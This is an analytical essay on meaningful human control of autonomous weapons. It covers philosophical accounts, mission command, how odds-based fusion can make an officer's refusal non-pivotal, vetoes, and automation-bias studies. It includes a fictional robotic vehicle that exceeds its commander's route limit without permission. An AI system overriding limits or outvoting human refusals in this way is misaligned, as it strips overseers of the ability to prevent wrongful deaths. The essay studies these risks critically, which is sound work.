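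Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. For this, the system has to register the relevant facts, and its behaviour has to change when those facts give people a reason to act differently. To make the factual part precise, they borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. For the officer's building, this gives two conditions:

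- If the building were a command post, the system would classify it as one.
- If the building were not a command post, the system would not classify it as one.

Both must hold across a wide range of situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It seemed to work well, but it was responding to the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A command-post classifier might have learned to detect aerials on roofs. It could label the officer's building correctly and still not track what matters, because it would give the same label to a taxi firm with the same aerials.

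Tracking can also fail when the label is correct. If the officer wants to wait until the family next door has gone out, but the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the system cannot act on that reason.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineers know that their classifier confuses taxi firms with command posts, but assume that an officer will check. The officer accepts responsibility for the strike, but believes that the engineers have solved such problems. In that case nobody meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

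The decision that makes someone responsible for a strike may come long before it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Likewise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers should make that check reasonably easy. If the officer had known for weeks that a minute was too short and said nothing, the officer would bear part of the responsibility for that silence. If a commander had imposed the limit without warning, that part would fall to the commander.

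Under these conditions, a commander can control a weapon without approving each shot. For example, a base in an empty desert might have a gun that fires automatically at incoming rockets. It engages only objects with the speed and path of a rocket, the airspace is closed, and the gun stops if an aircraft strays in. The commander has seen the test results, knows what could be misidentified as a rocket, and accepts responsibility for switching the gun on. If an ambulance helicopter flew over, the gun would not fire, which is what the commander would want. Both tracking and tracing are satisfied, partly because the base keeps other aircraft away. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane.

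Now suppose that the officer receives 100 nominations, of which 90 are real command posts and 10 are not, and approves them all because nothing the officer can see in a minute distinguishes the 10. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how reliable a system must be to count as tracking, so someone might argue that 90% is enough for some purpose. But the approvals contributed nothing to that figure, because the officer would have approved each strike whatever was in the building. In the 10 mistaken cases, neither the software nor the officer responded to the fact that mattered most.

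By this standard, the officer's one-minute approval isn't meaningful human control. The account explains the failure better than Sharkey's levels do, because under it a machine-made nomination would be acceptable if the officer had the time and means to find a mistake and act on it.

One difficulty with this account is whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the reasons may be those of designers, lawmakers or commanders. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful human control over it. Otherwise, a war criminal could escape blame by choosing such a weapon. Control therefore does not guarantee that a strike is lawful or decent, and people with different moral views may disagree about whether a given system tracks the relevant reasons.

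Another difficulty is that the account concentrates on responsibility. A weapon that attacked people could in principle satisfy both conditions without anyone having considered a particular death. People who, like Asaro and Heyns, want a human to decide out of respect for those who may be killed would still object. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that robots attacking without supervision in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful human control, but they did not rule out that future systems might be.

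### The moment of attack or the whole organisation

If control can come from decisions made long before a strike, focusing on the last person in the process may be a mistake. Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) develops this idea by examining how militaries carry out operations in practice. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a case study of a targeting mission had already questioned the assumption that people have meaningful control whenever an operator directly controls a crewed weapon.

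An air strike planned in advance shows why the assumption is doubtful. Horowitz and Scharre describe a strike in which commanders, lawyers and other staff authorise the target, and the pilot carries out the mission without having selected the target. Sensors and computers then help to find the target and guide the bomb. Little judgement about whether the target is lawful takes place in the cockpit. For Ekelhof, human control is distributed among the people in the wider military organisation who plan, check, authorise and carry out the attack. She concludes that "control" is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do.

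Others want a person to decide close to the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell require a person to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Additional Protocol I places a duty of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer from this that people must exercise judgement on each attack. If militaries came to treat a week of strikes across a province as one "attack", a commander could formally comply while knowing very little about any of the places hit.

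The two sides differ less than they seem to. Roff and Moyes also want control in design, training and command, and in a retrospective essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff described human control broadly as the structures people create to manage war. Ekelhof's account fits large militaries better than one based on a lone decision-maker. If a staff had studied the officer's building for a week, a one-minute final check might be adequate.

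But distributing control can leave nobody in control, because each person may assume that someone else has verified the building, as the engineers and the officer did above. Nobody in that invented case had studied the building, so the officer's approval doesn't amount to meaningful control even when we consider the whole organisation. Tracing is a useful safeguard because it requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects.

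Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss Roorda's argument that NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under control without an operator at the moment of attack. They agree that control need not be close to the strike in time or space. But they doubt that commanders yet understand such weapons well enough, and a procedure that requires a commander to assess a weapon does not provide that understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, whose list of what a general would have to consider includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, how likely an enemy is to take it over, and whether staff could switch it off immediately.

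### Different control for different weapons

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini reject a single standard. They argue that a rule strict enough for strikes among civilians could ban missile defences that few people object to, while one loose enough to allow those defences would permit too much among civilians. They propose letting the required control vary, as long as people always keep three roles. A person must be able to stop a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, be someone a court could hold criminally responsible, and make the life-and-death decisions as a moral agent.

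How much human control a weapon needs depends on what it is for, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose setting the level of control with "if–then" rules. If a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and works in a well-understood setting, it may be enough for a person to supervise it and override its choices. Features that make a weapon's behaviour less predictable, such as learning from experience or circling for hours in search of a target, call for more control.

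They adapt Sharkey's five levels to this purpose. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on any exceptions. Level 3, in which a person approves a target selected by software, could be enough when people have already chosen the target during planning. The person approving it then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.

Under this proposal, the verdict on the officer depends more on the circumstances. If the software first identified the building this afternoon, in a neighbourhood full of civilians, a one-minute approval is not enough. If planners examined and chose the building last week, one minute could be enough, provided the officer has a recent image and can see whether displaced families have moved in. But the proposal depends on agreement among states that don't yet agree on what control means. Someone also has to judge whether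 a setting is simple enough for an exception, and that judgement can become outdated, since a road that was empty when a weapon took off may be full of refugees an hour later.

### From control to command

Some military researchers would drop the word "control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose modelling the relationship between humans and machines on mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. The commander's intent covers the purpose, the general method and the desired result, and the commander also limits the risks that subordinates may take. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it for detailed instructions given in advance.

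Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. A machine with delegated authority could keep operating when the link fails. They add that responsibility never vanishes, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment.

In their fictional test case, a robotic vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report any change of route that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to send a message but has no signal, and it takes the detour without permission. The commander approves it afterwards.

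This is sensible in an evacuation but not in a strike, because a commander's approval to exceed a limit on civilian deaths is useless once the people are dead. Hepworth and colleagues also concede that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, can't exist between a person and a machine. A human subordinate can recognise and refuse an unlawful order, and can stand trial for obeying one. Having a person decide to deploy a machine doesn't settle Matthias's problem either, since that person may have been unable to predict what it would do.

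Meaningful human command might not require the officer's approval if a commander had set clear limits and the military had certified the system to work within them. That would require very good evidence that the system could tell a command post from a taxi firm. The criticism of constant supervision is fair but doesn't apply to every account of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already allow a person to exercise control through decisions made in advance, and they also require the system to respond to moral reasons, which a commander's intent doesn't guarantee.

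### Is the concept too vague to guide anyone?

The number of accounts can suggest that the phrase has no fixed content. Ekelhof wrote that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a definition it would be a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seemed to settle problems but left them untouched. A decade later, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition, and noted that the United States had criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous. Philosophers who like the existing framework are also still revising it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, sought to resolve an ambiguity in it before applying it in practice.

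Article 36 (2016) described "meaningful human control" as a way to structure debate, and for Roff and Moyes the word "meaningful" marks what negotiators still have to work out. The phrase is vague because its promoters never offered it as a finished rule, but that makes it too vague for a weapons designer or an officer to follow.

A better reply is that law often works with open standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and no statute lists everything that includes. Judges decide what it requires case by case, and later drivers and judges learn from their decisions. "Meaningful" could become clearer in the same way, and to some extent it already has. Every account here denies that a person who presses a button when the bulb lights up has meaningful control. Sharkey disagrees with Horowitz and Scharre about a great deal, but all three would reject the officer's one-minute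 approval as described. They disagree about automatic missile defences, which Horowitz and Scharre think people already control adequately and which Sharkey's levels rule out. "Meaningful" is therefore vague in the same way as "reasonable", since it settles some cases and leaves others in dispute.

The comparison with "reasonable" is limited, because courts defined that word in public, after hearing from people who had been harmed. Militaries keep most targeting files secret, and few of the people they bomb get a hearing. If practice alone defines the standard, the organisations it is meant to restrain will mostly define it. Published investigations and independent reviews of weapons could make the process more like that of the courts. Explicit tests would also help, such as Cook's proposal in *Taming Killer Robots* to assess each system by time, geography and discernment.

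Critics also suspect that the concept, once defined, adds nothing. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* points out that the law of war already requires attackers to gather information about the target, the area and the weapon's effects. But judgement also requires that the person who approves the strike sees this information, has time to read it and can act on it. These are separate conditions, and a system can meet the legal duty to gather information while failing all of them. Roff and Moyes add that the meaning of terms such as "attack" can broaden as technology changes, so a requirement of human control could stop lawyers from stretching them too far.

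Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to respond to the relevant reasons on a "sufficient" number of occasions, but don't say how many. This vagueness is most harmful when a designer needs a number, for example to set the weight of the officer's rating in a fused score.

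## Can a person's refusal still change the outcome when it is combined with machine scores?

A designer could weight the officer's rating by how often officers are right. Amar Marathe and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a more flexible method in *The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018). Their framework combines information from people and machines and "privileges" some sources, giving them special rights for a time based on the task, the goal and what each person or machine is good at. For example, a rested analyst might count for a lot when the scene is unfamiliar, and a classifier might count for more when thousands of images need sorting quickly.

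### The person as a sensor

In a laboratory announcement, *New study challenges long-accepted views on human-autonomy interaction* (2017), Marathe explained that designers often treat the human as a failsafe for when the technology performs badly, but that even skilled people make mistakes when they are tired or inattentive. The framework therefore treats the human as "a special class of sensor" rather than the "ultimate and absolute command arbiter".

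The same announcement describes the human as a "primary, critical and central authority". It adds that technical systems will be able to detect and mitigate human decisions that would lead to dysfunction or catastrophe. These descriptions are compatible if "central" means that the person's input usually counts for most, but not if it means that the person has the last word, because a system that can mitigate human decisions can also mitigate a refusal.

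The evidence for the framework doesn't settle whether a person's refusal can still change the outcome. Marathe and colleagues ran a series of simulations, which they describe as a proof of concept, and found that the human-machine team became more accurate and handled more work. The results don't show who has authority when the person and the machine disagree. Marathe listed later studies that had applied the approach to driving, target detection, and command and control.

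Related experiments in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)* (Marathe, Files and colleagues, 2017) treated people as sensors. They used data from 18 people who watched photographs flash past at five per second and pressed a button when they saw a target, such as a chair or a door, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. People usually pressed the button two to five photographs late, so software estimated from reaction times which photograph each person had meant. The software then combined the human responses with the output of four object-detection programs.

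The team scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects without false alarms. With the best fusion method, the programs alone scored 0.309, and adding the button presses of five participants raised the average to 0.322. Adding three readings of their brain signals as well lowered it to 0.303, below the score of the programs alone. Perfect knowledge of which photographs contained a target would have raised the score only to 0.385, because it would not have shown where in the photograph the object was. Object detectors have improved greatly since then, so a hurried button press would probably add less today.

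Marathe and colleagues also wanted to measure how reliable a person is from moment to moment, and to give less weight to decisions made during unreliable periods. This makes sense for sorting photographs of chairs, but it would mean the officer's "no" could stop a strike in the morning and fail to stop the same strike at the end of a long shift, without the officer knowing that its weight had changed.

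Some of the signals soldiers provide aren't decisions. Tweedell's *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems* describes "opportunistic sensing", which collects data from what soldiers are already doing. Motion sensors on a rifle let software distinguish raising the weapon, aiming steadily, following a moving target, switching between targets and firing, with 95% accuracy. The Army wants to use such data to train and stabilise software that recognises targets. But a soldier might aim steadily at a doorway because an enemy is there, or because a child is there and the rifle's sight gives the best view. If software counted steady aim as evidence of a target, soldiers would contribute to decisions about targets without making a decision themselves.

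Chan, Ruspini and colleagues (2005), in *Human-aided multi-sensor fusion*, proposed a method for adding human input to sensor fusion before this programme began, and illustrated it with missile defence. Not everyone at the Army Research Laboratory wanted to reduce the human's authority. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, held that all combat systems are subject to ultimate human control, and that a software agent is subordinate to its supervisor as a soldier is to a commander. Whether a fused score is compatible with that principle depends on how the score is calculated.

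### How the odds combine

The standard rule for combining evidence uses odds. If a building is as likely to be a command post as not, the odds are 1. If it is nine times as likely to be one as not, the odds are 9 and the probability is 9/10, or 0.90. In general, the probability is the odds divided by one more than the odds.

Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the building is a command post than if it isn't. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of command posts and 10% of other buildings. Its "yes" has a ratio of 90/10, or 9. If the inputs are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely, the rule is:

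posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio × …

The prior odds are those before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are those afterwards.

In the invented case, suppose that the prior odds are even and that software launches a strike if the final probability is at least 0.85. Two classifiers flag the building, each with a ratio of 9. The officer is as accurate as either classifier, approving 90% of command posts and 10% of other buildings. The officer therefore refuses 10% of command posts and 90% of other buildings, so a refusal has a ratio of 1/9.

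| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 | 0.50 |
| First classifier: yes | 9 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Second classifier: yes | 9 | 81 | 0.99 |
| Officer: no | 1/9 | 9 | 0.90 |

The strike goes ahead even though the officer refused, because the refusal lowered the probability but not below the threshold. If the officer had approved, the odds would have been 729 to 1 and the strike would also have gone ahead.

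An input is *pivotal* if changing it alone would change the outcome. The officer's answer isn't pivotal here, even though the software gives it the same weight as each classifier. With these numbers, the officer is pivotal only when the probability from the machines alone is between about 39% and 98%. Below that range a "yes" isn't enough to cause a strike, and above it the strike goes ahead even if the officer says "no". When more machines agree, the result falls above the range more often, so a military could make the officer irrelevant just by adding classifiers.

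Someone who wasn't pivotal may still share responsibility. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an earlier measure that sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the person pivotal. If the officer had approved the strike, one change, a "no" from one classifier, would have made that approval pivotal, so the officer's responsibility would be 1/2. This fits Fischer and Ravizza's view that responsibility doesn't depend on having been able to change the result.

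### Evidence that counts twice

The calculation assumed that the two classifiers were independent. If both instead flagged the building because of the same old database entry listing it as a headquarters, the second "yes" adds no evidence, so the two should count once. With this change alone, the odds are 1 × 9 × 1/9 = 1, the probability is 0.50, and the officer's refusal stops the strike.

The overlap need not be complete. If the shared entry accounts for a factor of 3 in each classifier's ratio, and separate photographs account for the other factor of 3, the correct combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. With the officer's "no", the odds are 3 and the probability is 0.75, which is still too low for a strike.

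Engineers who build navigation systems for robots call this problem double counting. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), it can happen when two streams of data share a source of noise or rely on the same map, or when one stream already includes measurements from the other. Treating such streams as independent makes the combined estimate overconfident. *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020) examines the same error when the estimate is a category, such as the kind of object a robot has seen. Counting shared data twice makes the leading category look more probable than it should, and if those data are wrong, the error can be large.

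In a network, the effect can build up without anyone adding evidence. *State Estimation* (2026) works through a case in which two agents repeatedly exchange estimates based on the same original observation. Each treats the other's message as new, and the uncertainty they calculate shrinks towards zero. The textbook compares this to a rumour that people come to accept as true. Something similar could happen in a headquarters if a classifier flags a building, a clerk records it as a "probable command post", another program reads the record and raises the building's score, and an analyst takes the higher score as confirmation.

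If the software has a record of which evidence two sources share, it can multiply their ratios and divide by the ratio of the shared part. In the first example, that is 9 × 9 ÷ 9 = 9. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that doing this exactly requires tracking the "pedigree" of every piece of information sent or received. This is difficult even among robots whose engineers wrote all the software, and harder with intelligence records that staff have copied, summarised or received from an ally who doesn't name sources.

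When nobody knows how correlated two estimates are, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends covariance intersection, a more cautious method that combines them safely but loses some precision. An equivalent for the officer's case would average the classifiers' evidence instead of multiplying it, so two ratios of 9 would give 9. If the classifiers really were independent, this would waste good evidence, and some real command posts would escape. That seems acceptable when the alternative is to bomb a building because of one outdated record.

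### An officer who has seen the machine's answer

A person's answer can also repeat what a machine has already contributed. An officer who sees the label "command post" on the screen before examining the original photographs may partly repeat it, whereas one who examines them without seeing the label adds new evidence. Experiments on automation bias have measured how strongly people follow such prompts, but hypothetical numbers are enough to show how this repetition affects the odds.

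Suppose the officer, after seeing the label, approves 95% of real command posts and 60% of other buildings. The officer's "yes" is then 95/60, or about 1.6, times as likely for a real command post as for another building. The independent reviewer approves 90% of real command posts and 10% of other buildings, so the ratio for that reviewer's "yes" is 9.

If the software still assigns a ratio of 9 to the influenced officer's approval, it can launch a strike that the evidence doesn't justify. If the machines' evidence gives odds of only 3, a probability of 0.75, an approval worth 9 raises the odds to 27 and the probability to 0.96, well above the threshold. At its true value of about 1.6, the same approval raises the odds to 4.75 and the probability to 0.83, which is below the threshold. The officer is pivotal here, but the approval causes an unjustified strike that would not have happened without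 it.

The officer's refusals are stronger evidence than the officer's approvals. This officer refuses 5% of real command posts and 40% of other buildings, so a refusal has a ratio of 5/40, or 1/8, almost as strong as the independent reviewer's 1/9. Someone who usually goes along with the machine has probably noticed something when they refuse. But the officer refuses too rarely: out of 100 wrongly labelled buildings, the independent reviewer would object to 90 and the influenced officer to only 40. A designer who reduced the weight of all the officer's answers because the approvals are weak evidence would also discount those 40 useful objections.

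### Weight, veto and limits set in advance

One way to protect those objections is to give the officer a veto, so that no strike happens if the officer refuses, whatever the other inputs are. The table compares a veto with a weighted answer, which has a ratio of 9 for "yes" and 1/9 for "no", and with an arrangement in which the officer only set limits earlier in the day. In the veto and limits columns, software proposes or launches a strike when the machines alone reach 85%.

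| Probability from the machines alone | Is a weighted answer pivotal? | Is the answer pivotal with a veto? | Is a later objection pivotal if the officer only set limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | No | No |
| 70% | Yes | No | No |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 99% | No | Yes | No |

An officer whose judgement is weighted alongside the machine scores can cause a strike at a machine score of 70% that the machines alone would not have caused, but can't prevent one at 99%. An officer with a veto can't cause a strike when the evidence is weak, but can stop one even when it is strong. If the human decision is meant to prevent wrongful deaths, a veto gives the officer influence where it is most needed.

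When an officer sets limits in advance, their refusal can change the outcome before the weapon is activated. Excluding a street from the area of operation spares every building on it, however high the classifiers score them. Once the weapon is active, the officer's view of a particular building within the limits has no effect.

A veto can also expire. Barnes and colleagues describe missile defences that an operator can override until a critical time limit, after which the system fires automatically, so failing to decide in time has the same effect as approving. This may be the only workable rule for an incoming missile. But in the case of the officer's building, the strike would go ahead if the officer were still unsure after a minute. Requiring approval before any strike avoids this, and it gives a different result from an expiring veto only when the officer doesn't answer in time.

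Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, would rate even a reliable veto lower. They model a machine that consults a person during a computation, and call the consultation a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. Stopping the machine doesn't count as an output, so a person who can only let it continue or stop it is doing "trivial monitoring", although they accept that this can be a crucial safety role. In their example of a route planner, a driver who can only accept or reject a single route is monitoring, one who picks from several makes the final choice, and one who helps to plan from the start has more influence still.

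"Trivial" is misleading for lethal decisions, because the difference between a strike and no strike is the one that matters most to the people in the building. But the classification does show that a veto gives a person no way to choose a smaller bomb or wait until the evening. Chiodo and colleagues also point out that it is hard for an outsider to prove that a person's answers matter, since a machine could collect many answers and then discard or even invert them.

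### How much does a person with the last word contribute?

Even a person whose decision is final may add little. Douer and Meyer model an officer who sees a machine's classification, has some separate information, and then decides whether to engage. They measure the officer's share of causal responsibility as the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's classification is known:

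responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is whether an engagement happens, Y is the machine's classification, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the officer always follows the machine, knowing Y removes all uncertainty about Z and the share is 0. If the officer's decisions are independent of the machine's output, the share is 1. If the machine flags half of all objects and the officer overrides it for 10% of flagged objects and 10% of unflagged ones, the share is about 47%. If both override rates are 3%, the share is about 19%.

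Douer and Meyer then calculated what a perfectly rational officer would do. They expressed the officer's and the machine's ability to tell targets from other objects as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average reading for targets and the average for other objects. When the machine's ability was more than twice the officer's, the officer's share fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero. The officer could overrule the machine in every case, but usually had no good reason to. They concluded that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

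This is a useful warning that a veto does not guarantee influence, but the measure has two weaknesses as a test of meaningful control. First, it tracks where decisions come from, not how good they are, so an officer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. Second, it averages over all cases, so an officer who rightly overruled the machine three times in a hundred would score low, even if doing so saved everyone in three buildings.

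The model also assumes that the officer and the machine observe unrelated properties of the target, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. An officer who sees only the machine's label has no separate information and cannot improve the identification of targets, but can still raise the measured share by disagreeing at random.

### When outvoting the officer would be more accurate

The best argument against a veto is that it can make decisions worse. In the earlier example, where the classifiers were independent and the officer refused, 90 out of 100 such buildings are command posts if the ratios are correct. Vetoing all 100 strikes would spare the 10 other buildings, but it would also leave the 90 command posts standing, and if those are directing artillery onto a town, people there will die as well. Few people would want a hospital to let one tired doctor overrule two reliable and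 independent tests, and it isn't obvious why an army should let one officer do the same.

This argument deserves serious attention, particularly from anyone who supports human control because it reduces mistakes. It is also likely to get stronger. Douer and Meyer expect future autonomous weapons to outperform people at many critical tasks, including telling combatants from non-combatants.

But it depends on knowing the ratios, which may be wrong in a war. A military may have tested the classifiers in another city, or before the enemy changed its habits. The officer's 1/9 is also an average over all refusals, from vague unease to first-hand knowledge. Suppose a colleague has just phoned to say the army has left and a school has moved in. If the call gives the officer's refusal a ratio of 1/1,000, the odds fall from 81 to 0.081 and the probability to about 7%. Software that gives every "no"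 the same weight would still calculate 90% and bomb the school. Letting the officer enter a degree of certainty would help, if there was time.

The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is judged to be. Striking at a probability of 0.85 or above is the right policy if bombing the wrong building is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as bad as sparing a real command post. Whoever chose 0.85 made that judgement, perhaps without realising it, and applied it equally to a bunker in a field and a flat above a nursery. Douer and Meyer separate a person's ability to identify targets from the values that person attaches to different mistakes. In their model, even an officer with a third of the machine's ability had a share of 40–50% when their standard for engaging was more than ten times stricter or looser than the machine's, but the share fell below 10% when the two standards were similar.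 An officer who cares much more about civilian deaths than the designers did has good reason to overrule a machine that is better at identifying targets.

### A refusal that isn't about the facts

So far, the officer's "no" has meant "I don't think this is a command post". It could instead mean "I'm sure this is a command post, but a strike would kill the family next door, and that would be disproportionate." In that case, the officer agrees with both classifiers about what the building is, and agreement from more classifiers wouldn't weaken the objection. Multiplying the odds by 1/9 would wrongly treat this moral and legal judgement as evidence that the building isn't a command post.

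In the example, the software launches the attack because the building is still 90% likely to be a command post, which the officer never disputed. If the classifiers had shared their evidence, the software would have called off the attack but recorded the probability as 50%. That evening, with the family away, another officer might see that figure and decide not to attack a real command post. If engineers used the refusal as training data, labelled "not a target", the classifier would learn incorrectly what command posts look like.

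Software could instead handle the objection by raising the threshold when civilians are nearby, but that would be another fixed rule for proportionality, set before anyone knew what the command post was doing. The accuracy argument can't justify such a rule, because measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with. Investigators can't establish whether destroying a building was worth four lives in the way they can later establish whether it was a command post.

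A refusal often mixes factual and moral judgement. An officer who calls a strike disproportionate may believe that ten people live next door when the house is empty, and a thermal camera could correct that. It is therefore reasonable to use machine data to challenge the facts behind a moral judgement. If the officer still refuses after seeing the correction, the remaining disagreement is moral, and the mach

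 scores give no grounds for outvoting it. An officer's moral judgement can also be poor, and a superior may have good grounds to overrule it. The superior would then have to consider the neighbours and answer for the decision, whereas giving the classifiers more weight does not require anyone to do either.

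## How often do people catch a machine's mistake?

An officer's veto protects the people in a building only if the officer notices that something is wrong. How often people notice varies widely between experiments. When a robot disagreed at random with university students about whether a target was an enemy, the students deferred to it more than half the time. West Point cadets followed an AI's wrong advice about one time in twelve when it concerned an aircraft they could check for themselves. People also reject good advice, and this mistake matters more as machines improve.

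### Following the machine and failing to look

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew on their instruments alone did better than those who had its help.

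Research on automation bias distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the officer approves a strike on a taxi firm because the software labelled it a command post. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The officer might never look at the house next door because the software drew no box around it. Errors of omission make it especially hard to meet the duty to take precautions, since a system built to find enemy headquarters may not flag a family that moved in yesterday.

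People can miss a machine's mistakes for reasons other than laziness or blind trust. Alberdi et al. (2009), who reviewed how people miss things that an alerting system does not flag, warned that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests training or new procedures as the cure, and these don't address every cause. An officer with one minute will sensibly look first where the software points, and may run out of time before looking anywhere else, even with little trust in the software.

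Professional skill does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of airline-style "glass cockpits", which have electronic displays and extensive automation. Trying to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact and may only show that careful pilots also feel responsible. Pilots were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An officer might therefore sincerely but wrongly tell an inquiry that everything on the screen had supported the label.

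Adding a second person may not help catch a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction, and as likely to miss a problem that the automation failed to report. Training people about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

### Random advice about whom to kill

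*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied simulated drone strikes instead of cockpits. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike, and explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. After a robot gave its answer, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

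The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but it did not process the images at all. It agreed with the participant in half of the 12 rounds and disagreed in the other half, whether or not the participant was right.

| | Students in a laboratory (135) | US adults online (423) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
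| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The 41.3% score is worse than a coin toss, although the advice was random. When the robot disagreed, it could be right only if the participant had been wrong, which happened about 35% of the time online. A participant who always switched to the robot's answer would therefore have scored about 35% in those rounds. Accuracy barely fell when the robot agreed, so the loss over all 12 rounds was roughly half as large, about 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group. Agreement still raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though it was random.

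The robot's appearance mattered little. Students responded in much the same way to a life-sized robot in the room and to a projection of it. Online, 65.1% of answers still changed when the advice came from a plain machine through a text box. Participants who thought the robot intelligent were more likely to give way. Participants were also more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so they followed bad advice to hold fire more often than bad advice to shoot.

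Holbrook and colleagues fairly describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI, but the participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and could not look again. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds. Online participants rated the robot's ability at this task well above their own. Someone who is unsure and thinks the robot is better at the task has a reason to change their answer. The participants' position therefore resembles that of an officer who sees a label without the photographs behind it. An officer who could reopen the photographs might do much better.

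### Knowledge of AI and military training

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people recommendations they could check. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. They were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this source was either extensively tested or still in training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

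People who knew least about AI were somewhat reluctant to take its advice, and people who knew a little relied on it most. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners learn enough to feel confident but not enough to see what they don't know.

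The finding is plausible, and it suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer more trusting without making them better at spotting errors, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. The curve includes every changed answer, even those where the AI had corrected a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and taking advice is not obviously a bias in someone who is guessing. Skill also mattered, since people with a perfect practice score changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

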